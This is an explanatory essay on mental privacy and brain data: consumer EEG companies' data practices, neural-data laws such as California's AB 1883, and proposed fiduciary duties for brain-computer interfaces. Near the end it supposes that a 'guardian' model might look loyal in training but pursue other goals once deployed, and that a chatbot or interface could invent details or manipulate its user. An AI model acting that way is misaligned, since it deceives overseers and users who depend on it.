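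Even an accurate test runs into trouble when the trait is rare. Imagine a headset that classifies 80% of people correctly, whether or not they use a drug, and a company where 50 of 1,000 employees do. The headset flags 40 of the users. It also flags 190 of the 950 employees who don't use the drug, so about five out of six accusations are false. (These numbers are invented, but any rare trait gives the same sort of result.)

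### What the companies keep

Claims about data practices are easier to verify, since anyone can read a privacy policy. Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual- or augmented-reality headsets, and fitness wearables. All the interface and fitness companies collected data that could be used to infer mental states, at least in some circumstances. Five of the six headset companies either did so or had policies vague enough to allow it. The exception was Magic Leap, which guaranteed that one of its headsets processes biometric information on the device.

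Most of the companies gave broad purposes such as "providing the Services". Only Apple said it encrypts biometric data so that its own employees cannot read it. Meta, Microsoft and the fitness company WHOOP promised not to sell personal data but reserved the right to use it to target advertisements. Nine companies shared de-identified or aggregate data with third parties, and none of the others that collected biometric data clearly ruled this out.

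The best-known review of this kind is *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), which covers 30 consumer neurotechnology companies for the Neurorights Foundation. Accounts of its main result differ. Magee and colleagues write that all 30 companies retained broad rights over the neural data they collected. Scientific American reports that "nearly all" of them have complete control over users' data, and an article on the Chinese site Huxiu reports that all but one have unrestricted access. The disagreement is over one company, so it matters little to customers choosing among the others.

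In November 2026 an investigation by the journal Science and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network showed what such rights can mean in practice. Tom's Hardware reports in *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* that consumer companies have collected tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several were using it to develop brain foundation models without at first saying so in their privacy policies. One was Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes Muse, which trained its model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*. When Science asked about this, the company's marketing chief agreed that users should be explicitly informed, and Interaxon changed its policy to mention the training.

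Muse had advertised the model in a press release the year before, but had not told customers that their own sleep data was used to build it. The investigators also looked at 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly ruled out selling it, more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a new owner in an acquisition, and four had no privacy policy.

The amount of data available helps explain the temptation to train AI models on customers' brain recordings. Interaxon's 50,000 hours already exceed the roughly 40,000 used to train the research model BrainWave, and the industry's total is hundreds of times larger. If a shortage of recordings is holding brain foundation models back, recordings of customers' sleep are the obvious way to fill it. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), including Farahany, argue in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that using consumer data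 this way raises new ethical questions, because such data used to come from tightly governed clinics and laboratories.

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training. It is unclear how much this protects people, because EEG is somewhat distinctive to each person. Martinovic and colleagues cite an experiment on 79 people in which software correctly accepted a person's brain rhythms 95% of the time and correctly rejected other people's 87% of the time. At that rate, a search of 10,000 strangers would produce about 1,300 false matches, so EEG alone would rarely identify anybody. Other data could quickly narrow the list. Farahany writes in Scientific American that Entertech, a Chinese maker of brain wearables, has accumulated millions of raw EEG recordings along with personal information, and that its privacy policy also covers GPS signals and the websites a user may be visiting.

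Customers who object now can ask for their recordings to be deleted, but that may not undo the training. Bradbury notes that removing the influence of particular recordings from a model already trained on them is extremely difficult.

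## Protecting inferences about the mind in law and design

In Piedmont Exedra's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, Farahany fears that workers who think somebody may be watching their thoughts will censor themselves, avoiding thoughts that could upset an employer, such as organising a union. People need a private place to try out ideas they may later reject, and without one, she argues, they become less able to function as independent people.

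A consumer headset can't detect a thought about a union, but a worker who believes it can may still self-censor. Farahany's prediction is plausible but hard to test, since an experimenter would have to find out which thoughts people had avoided. It also implies, awkwardly, that exaggerated talk of mind reading could itself make people censor their thoughts.

Farahany wants the law to recognise cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She includes three rights under it. Mental privacy stops others from accessing or inferring a person's mental states without permission. Freedom of thought protects people from manipulation and from punishment for what they think. Self-determination lets people make their own choices about their brains, including whether to use neurotechnology, so a ban on implants would also conflict with cognitive liberty.

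International human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute but lets governments limit privacy when the public interest is strong enough. A government could therefore defend a drowsiness sensor for lorry drivers, but not a sensor meant to find dissidents.

### The gap in neural data laws

Most of the new laws protect data that come directly from the nervous system. In their 2024 article in the journal Neuron, Magee and colleagues argue that this boundary is wrong, because heart rate, eye movements and other signals can support the same inferences.

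Their main example is a 2024 Colorado law, House Bill 24-1058. The legislature explained that neural data are extremely sensitive because they can reveal health, emotions, mental states and cognitive functioning. Eye tracking can reveal some of these things too, but the law covers non-neural biological data only when a company uses them for identification. If a virtual-reality headset uses EEG to detect a wearer's interest in an advertisement, the recording is sensitive data, but a recording from an eye tracker that detects the same interest counts only if the company also uses it to identify the wearer.

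Lobbyists narrowed the bill, which originally covered biological data more broadly. Even for brain recordings, the resulting law may be weaker than Magee and colleagues suggest. It treats neural data as a kind of biological data, so a company could argue that the identification requirement also applies to EEG.

The article proposes protecting "cognitive biometric data" instead. The term covers neural data, together with data from other biometric sensors and biosensors, that could "be processed and used to infer mental states". These states include thoughts, feelings, desires and intentions.

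One complaint is that the category is vague, since almost any body sensor might qualify. Even step counts could be a sign of depression. Magee and colleagues reasonably reply that laws on biometric identification already face similar ambiguity, and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful cases.

It is a weaker answer to Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), Solove argues that AI undermines privacy law in two ways. AI produces information beyond what a company's privacy notice told people about. It also infers sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary data, which makes it nearly impossible to decide which data the law should classify as sensitive.

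If Solove is right, Farahany's category of cognitive biometric data, though very broad, is still too narrow. She told the news site CalMatters that neural data currently reveal less about workers than keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. Her category includes heart rate but not the content of a social media post, which may reveal more about someone's politics than a year of EEG recordings.

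In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) calls neural data protection necessary but far from sufficient, and wants a radical change in how the law regulates personal data generally. Farahany agrees with much of this diagnosis. She and Ienca told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted, that laws on raw neural data overlook what companies can infer by combining it with other digital data. Farahany and Solove disagree about the remedy, since the *Neuron* article would add another category to the system that Solove thinks is failing. Solove seems to have the better argument in principle, but a legislature can add a definition to an existing privacy law much more easily than it can rebuild the law.

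### A minimum standard

Magee and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for mental privacy, built from protections that existing laws already share. They draw on a survey of 23 jurisdictions:

| Protection | Jurisdictions | What it would mean for body-sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 17 | People opt in, and can change their choices later |
| Data minimisation and purpose limitation | 22 | Companies collect only what a stated purpose requires |
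| Data rights | 22 | People can see, correct and sometimes delete their data |
| Data security | 23 | Companies protect data with the best practical methods |

Minimisation concerns the kind of data as well as the amount. Apple's Vision Pro headset, for example, collects what users select but not what they look at. The right to correct data matters most for inferences, because a worker could dispute a low focus score but nobody can sensibly correct a raw EEG trace. It is unclear what evidence would settle such a dispute, since there is no good standard for measuring focus.

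Magee and colleagues would have devices process raw data locally by default, or encrypt it end to end if it must leave the device. This is practical for at least some products, since apps from Muse and Emotiv can already work offline. But software on a headset could still infer that the wearer is depressed and send the company only that inference. Magee and colleagues recognise this problem and rely mainly on informed consent to prevent it.

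That relies heavily on consent, even though Farahany expects people to sign away access voluntarily. An opt-in button offers little protection if the glasses won't work until the wearer presses it. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) adds that people may not fully understand or control the probabilistic inferences these technologies generate. Someone who agrees to sleep tracking today can't know what a better model will infer from the same recording in five years.

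### The law in late 2026

California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont all protect brain data to some extent, according to Piedmont Exedra. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) counts nine more bills introduced in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Solove points out that many definitions of neural data cover only the central nervous system. Meta's wristband falls outside those definitions because it records muscle activity. Even if a law includes peripheral nerves, people could still argue about whether a muscle's electrical response counts as neural data.

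California's workplace law, AB 1883, comes closer to what Farahany wants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes the other union-backed AI bills he approved that day. AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

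The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state or to collect neural data. The ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the sensor. The other ban depends on the source, and the definition of neural data excludes anything that a tool infers from non-neural information. The combination has some odd results:

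| What an employer's AI tool does | Likely position under AB 1883 |
|---|---|
| Scores focus from an EEG headband | Prohibited, except perhaps for safety |
| Infers anger from a face camera or heart-rate monitor | Prohibited, except perhaps for safety |
| Scores focus from a webcam that tracks the eyes | Probably allowed, because focus isn't clearly an emotional state |
| Predicts from messages who will join a union | Outside both bans |

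The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators removed a ban on inferring whether workers were engaging in protected activity. As a result, the bill doesn't cover software that might identify union organisers, although it does bar a headset that couldn't detect thoughts about a union. Other labour laws may apply to the software.

The safety exception is also loosely worded, since the law does not define safety. It seems to allow a fatigue headset for a lorry driver, but employers may try to apply it more broadly. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial for a large employer unless courts count every worker or every use separately.

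Federal protection is more limited. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it has to proceed case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. In September 2025, three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would require the commission to review how the law should protect neurotechnology data, though the review would not itself protect anyone's data. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, has also taken up the subject. A shared definition would make state laws more consistent if legislatures adopted it without each rewriting it.

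Farahany served on the expert group that wrote the first draft of UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, an international standard, and took part in the Paris negotiations to finalise the text, as she describes in an essay for CAFE. The recommendation gives governments a common starting point for reform, but Stanford Law School notes that it imposes no enforceable prohibitions.

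Magee and colleagues support their approach by citing the UNESCO draft, which included the category of cognitive biometric data. Farahany and Ienca helped write both documents, as the article discloses, so the draft is not independent support. The article also discloses that Farahany advises OpenBCI, which makes brain-recording equipment.

### Regulating the use of brain data

José Muñoz, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would rather regulate brain data by how people use it than by where it comes from. His 2026 essay in The Transmitter, *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, opens with a case in which he had supported the plaintiff, former Chilean senator Guido Girardi. Girardi had bought an EEG headset from Emotiv. Under the free licence, he couldn't get his own recordings, but the company could keep and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. In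 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights.

Muñoz argues that rules based on use can protect people without halting research. Definitions of neural data vary from state to state, which makes it harder for researchers in basic science to collect and share brain scans. A rule about use could restrict an employer who scores workers without restricting a laboratory that studies how memory works.

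Farahany has moved some way towards this view. In their 2025 paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that treating all neural data as equally sensitive could stifle research, and that low-resolution EEG may reveal little more than other data the law already regulates. Farahany also told JMIR Publications, a health research publisher, that biometric data deserve more protection if someone is using them to infer a mental state. By that test, a fitness company's heart-rate archive needs no extra protection until someone uses it to infer moods. The Neuron definition would protect the archive from the start because the data could support such an inference.

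The remaining disagreement is largely about when protection should begin. Farahany has good reason to want it to begin when data is collected, since a company can keep a recording and decode it later with a better model. Rules about use also depend on someone discovering it, and Interaxon did not disclose that it had trained AI on Muse customers' sleep recordings until journalists asked.

The two approaches can be combined. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44* (2025) describes a bill that would have required companies to use neural data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose for which they collected it, and then delete it. The bill would still have left a loophole if a company could list "training AI" among its purposes at the outset. It failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

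Girardi's victory did not settle what companies may infer from brain recordings. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the court dealt mainly with storing his recordings and selling the device, and did not fully specify how the law should treat scores or profiles that software later derives from the recordings.

### Does brain data need special rights?

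Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, with support from the Neurorights Foundation. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the Chilean digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, told JMIR Publications that the country's legal experts were split and that some doubted whether constitutional change was needed. He also worries that the debate distracts from other fundamental rights and data protection law.

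Girardi's case gives the sceptics some support. A company kept a customer's data and claimed the right to share them without specific approval. An ordinary privacy law could forbid this for any kind of personal data. Magee and colleagues say that Emotiv had to delete his recordings directly because of the new Chilean legislation. This shows that the legislation had an effect, but a general privacy law might have achieved the same result.

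Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who campaigns for neurorights, replied that existing rights and privacy laws are inadequate, that some of the criticism is "poorly informed", and that some critics may receive industry funding. The experts JMIR interviewed said they had received no funding from neurotechnology companies, and such funding would not make their arguments wrong.

Genetics provides a better case for special treatment. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that neural information needs its own rules, as genetic information does. Magee and colleagues also cite the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which they credit with letting people share genetic data without fear of misuse. But the comparison works better for brain recordings than for mental states. A genetic test is a distinct event, so lawmakers can define fairly clearly what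 a law covers. Moods and intentions also show up in faces, typing and shopping, which a special rule for the brain doesn't cover.

Farahany's position is somewhere between the two camps. Cognitive liberty builds on older rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. The Neuron article treats more specific neurorights as possible additions to its minimum standard.

### When the device answers for its user

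Bradford Smith has ALS and cannot speak. He was the third person to receive a Neuralink brain implant. He uses it to control a cursor, and the chatbot Grok helps him draft his replies. When people on X noticed how polished his answers were, he confirmed he was using Grok. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review.

In her CAFE essay, Farahany acknowledges how much this has given him. He can now communicate faster and outdoors, whereas his previous eye-tracking system worked only in low light. She thinks dismissing the words as not really his would take away the agency he has fought to regain. But Grok could invent a detail about his medical wishes. It could also influence him more subtly, since, as she told Nature, "What you express, you incorporate into your identity."

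Farahany's essay describes Grok as turning Smith's thoughts into polished sentences. This makes the chatbot sound closer to his brain than it is, because it works from text and the choices he makes with the cursor. Someone who answers email with a chatbot and a keyboard gets much the same help. The main difference is that writing without help probably takes Smith much more effort, which makes it harder for him to refuse a suggestion that is nearly right.

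Other implants do act on signals that their users haven't consciously produced. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down, played an on-screen piano through an implant that could detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play. She said it felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves". Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, says AI adds a dial that lets users trade agency for speed.

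This is why Farahany now says she worries "a lot more about what happens on the device". The Neuron article recommends local processing, but that does not remove this danger.

In her 2025 paper with Bhattacharjee and Pilkington, Farahany proposes imposing fiduciary duties, which are duties to act in another person's interest. The idea builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". The law imposes such duties on doctors and lawyers because their clients depend on them and can't easily check their work. Users of a brain-computer interface are in a similar position, since they can't see how the software interprets their signals and it may act before they can intervene.

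The paper proposes three duties. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare ahead of profit and third parties, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care requires competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only under narrow conditions that the user has agreed to.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest building these duties into the software by using two models. One decodes brain signals and proposes an action, and the other, a "guardian" model, checks the proposal and can block it. For example, when a paralysed person is about to reach for a cup with a robotic arm, the decoder may detect preparation for the movement before the person is aware of intending it. The guardian would let the arm become more responsive, but would not let it move until the conscious intention appeared.

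This rule is sensible, but the guardian has to distinguish preparation from intention using the same noisy recording as the decoder, so it may make the same mistakes. The proposal also includes continuous monitoring because, when sensors degrade, the model fills in the missing signals, and at some point it is fabricating data rather than usefully repairing it.

They acknowledge that a model could learn to look loyal during training but pursue other goals once deployed, and that a developer under financial pressure could change the safeguards. They therefore also call for outside review and enforceable legal remedies. Those remedies would have to apply to the company, since a guardian model can't pay damages. But a company also answers to shareholders, so if a slightly more manipulative interface sold more subscriptions, a court would have to decide whose interests came first.

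It is also hard to say what loyalty requires when users want something that may be bad for them. If Bradford Smith wanted to post an insult, a guardian that blocked it for his own good would take away some of the independence the implant gave him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI, which seems right for an insult but would be risky if a manipulative system had shaped the user's wishes.

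The fiduciary proposal avoids some of the difficulty of defining sensitive data, because the duties follow from the company's power over its user. That brings Farahany closer to Solove and Muñoz than the Neuron definition does. But the duties would bind only the companies that provide the interface. An employer who buys a focus score from one of them, or calculates one from keystrokes, would not owe the worker the same duty of loyalty.
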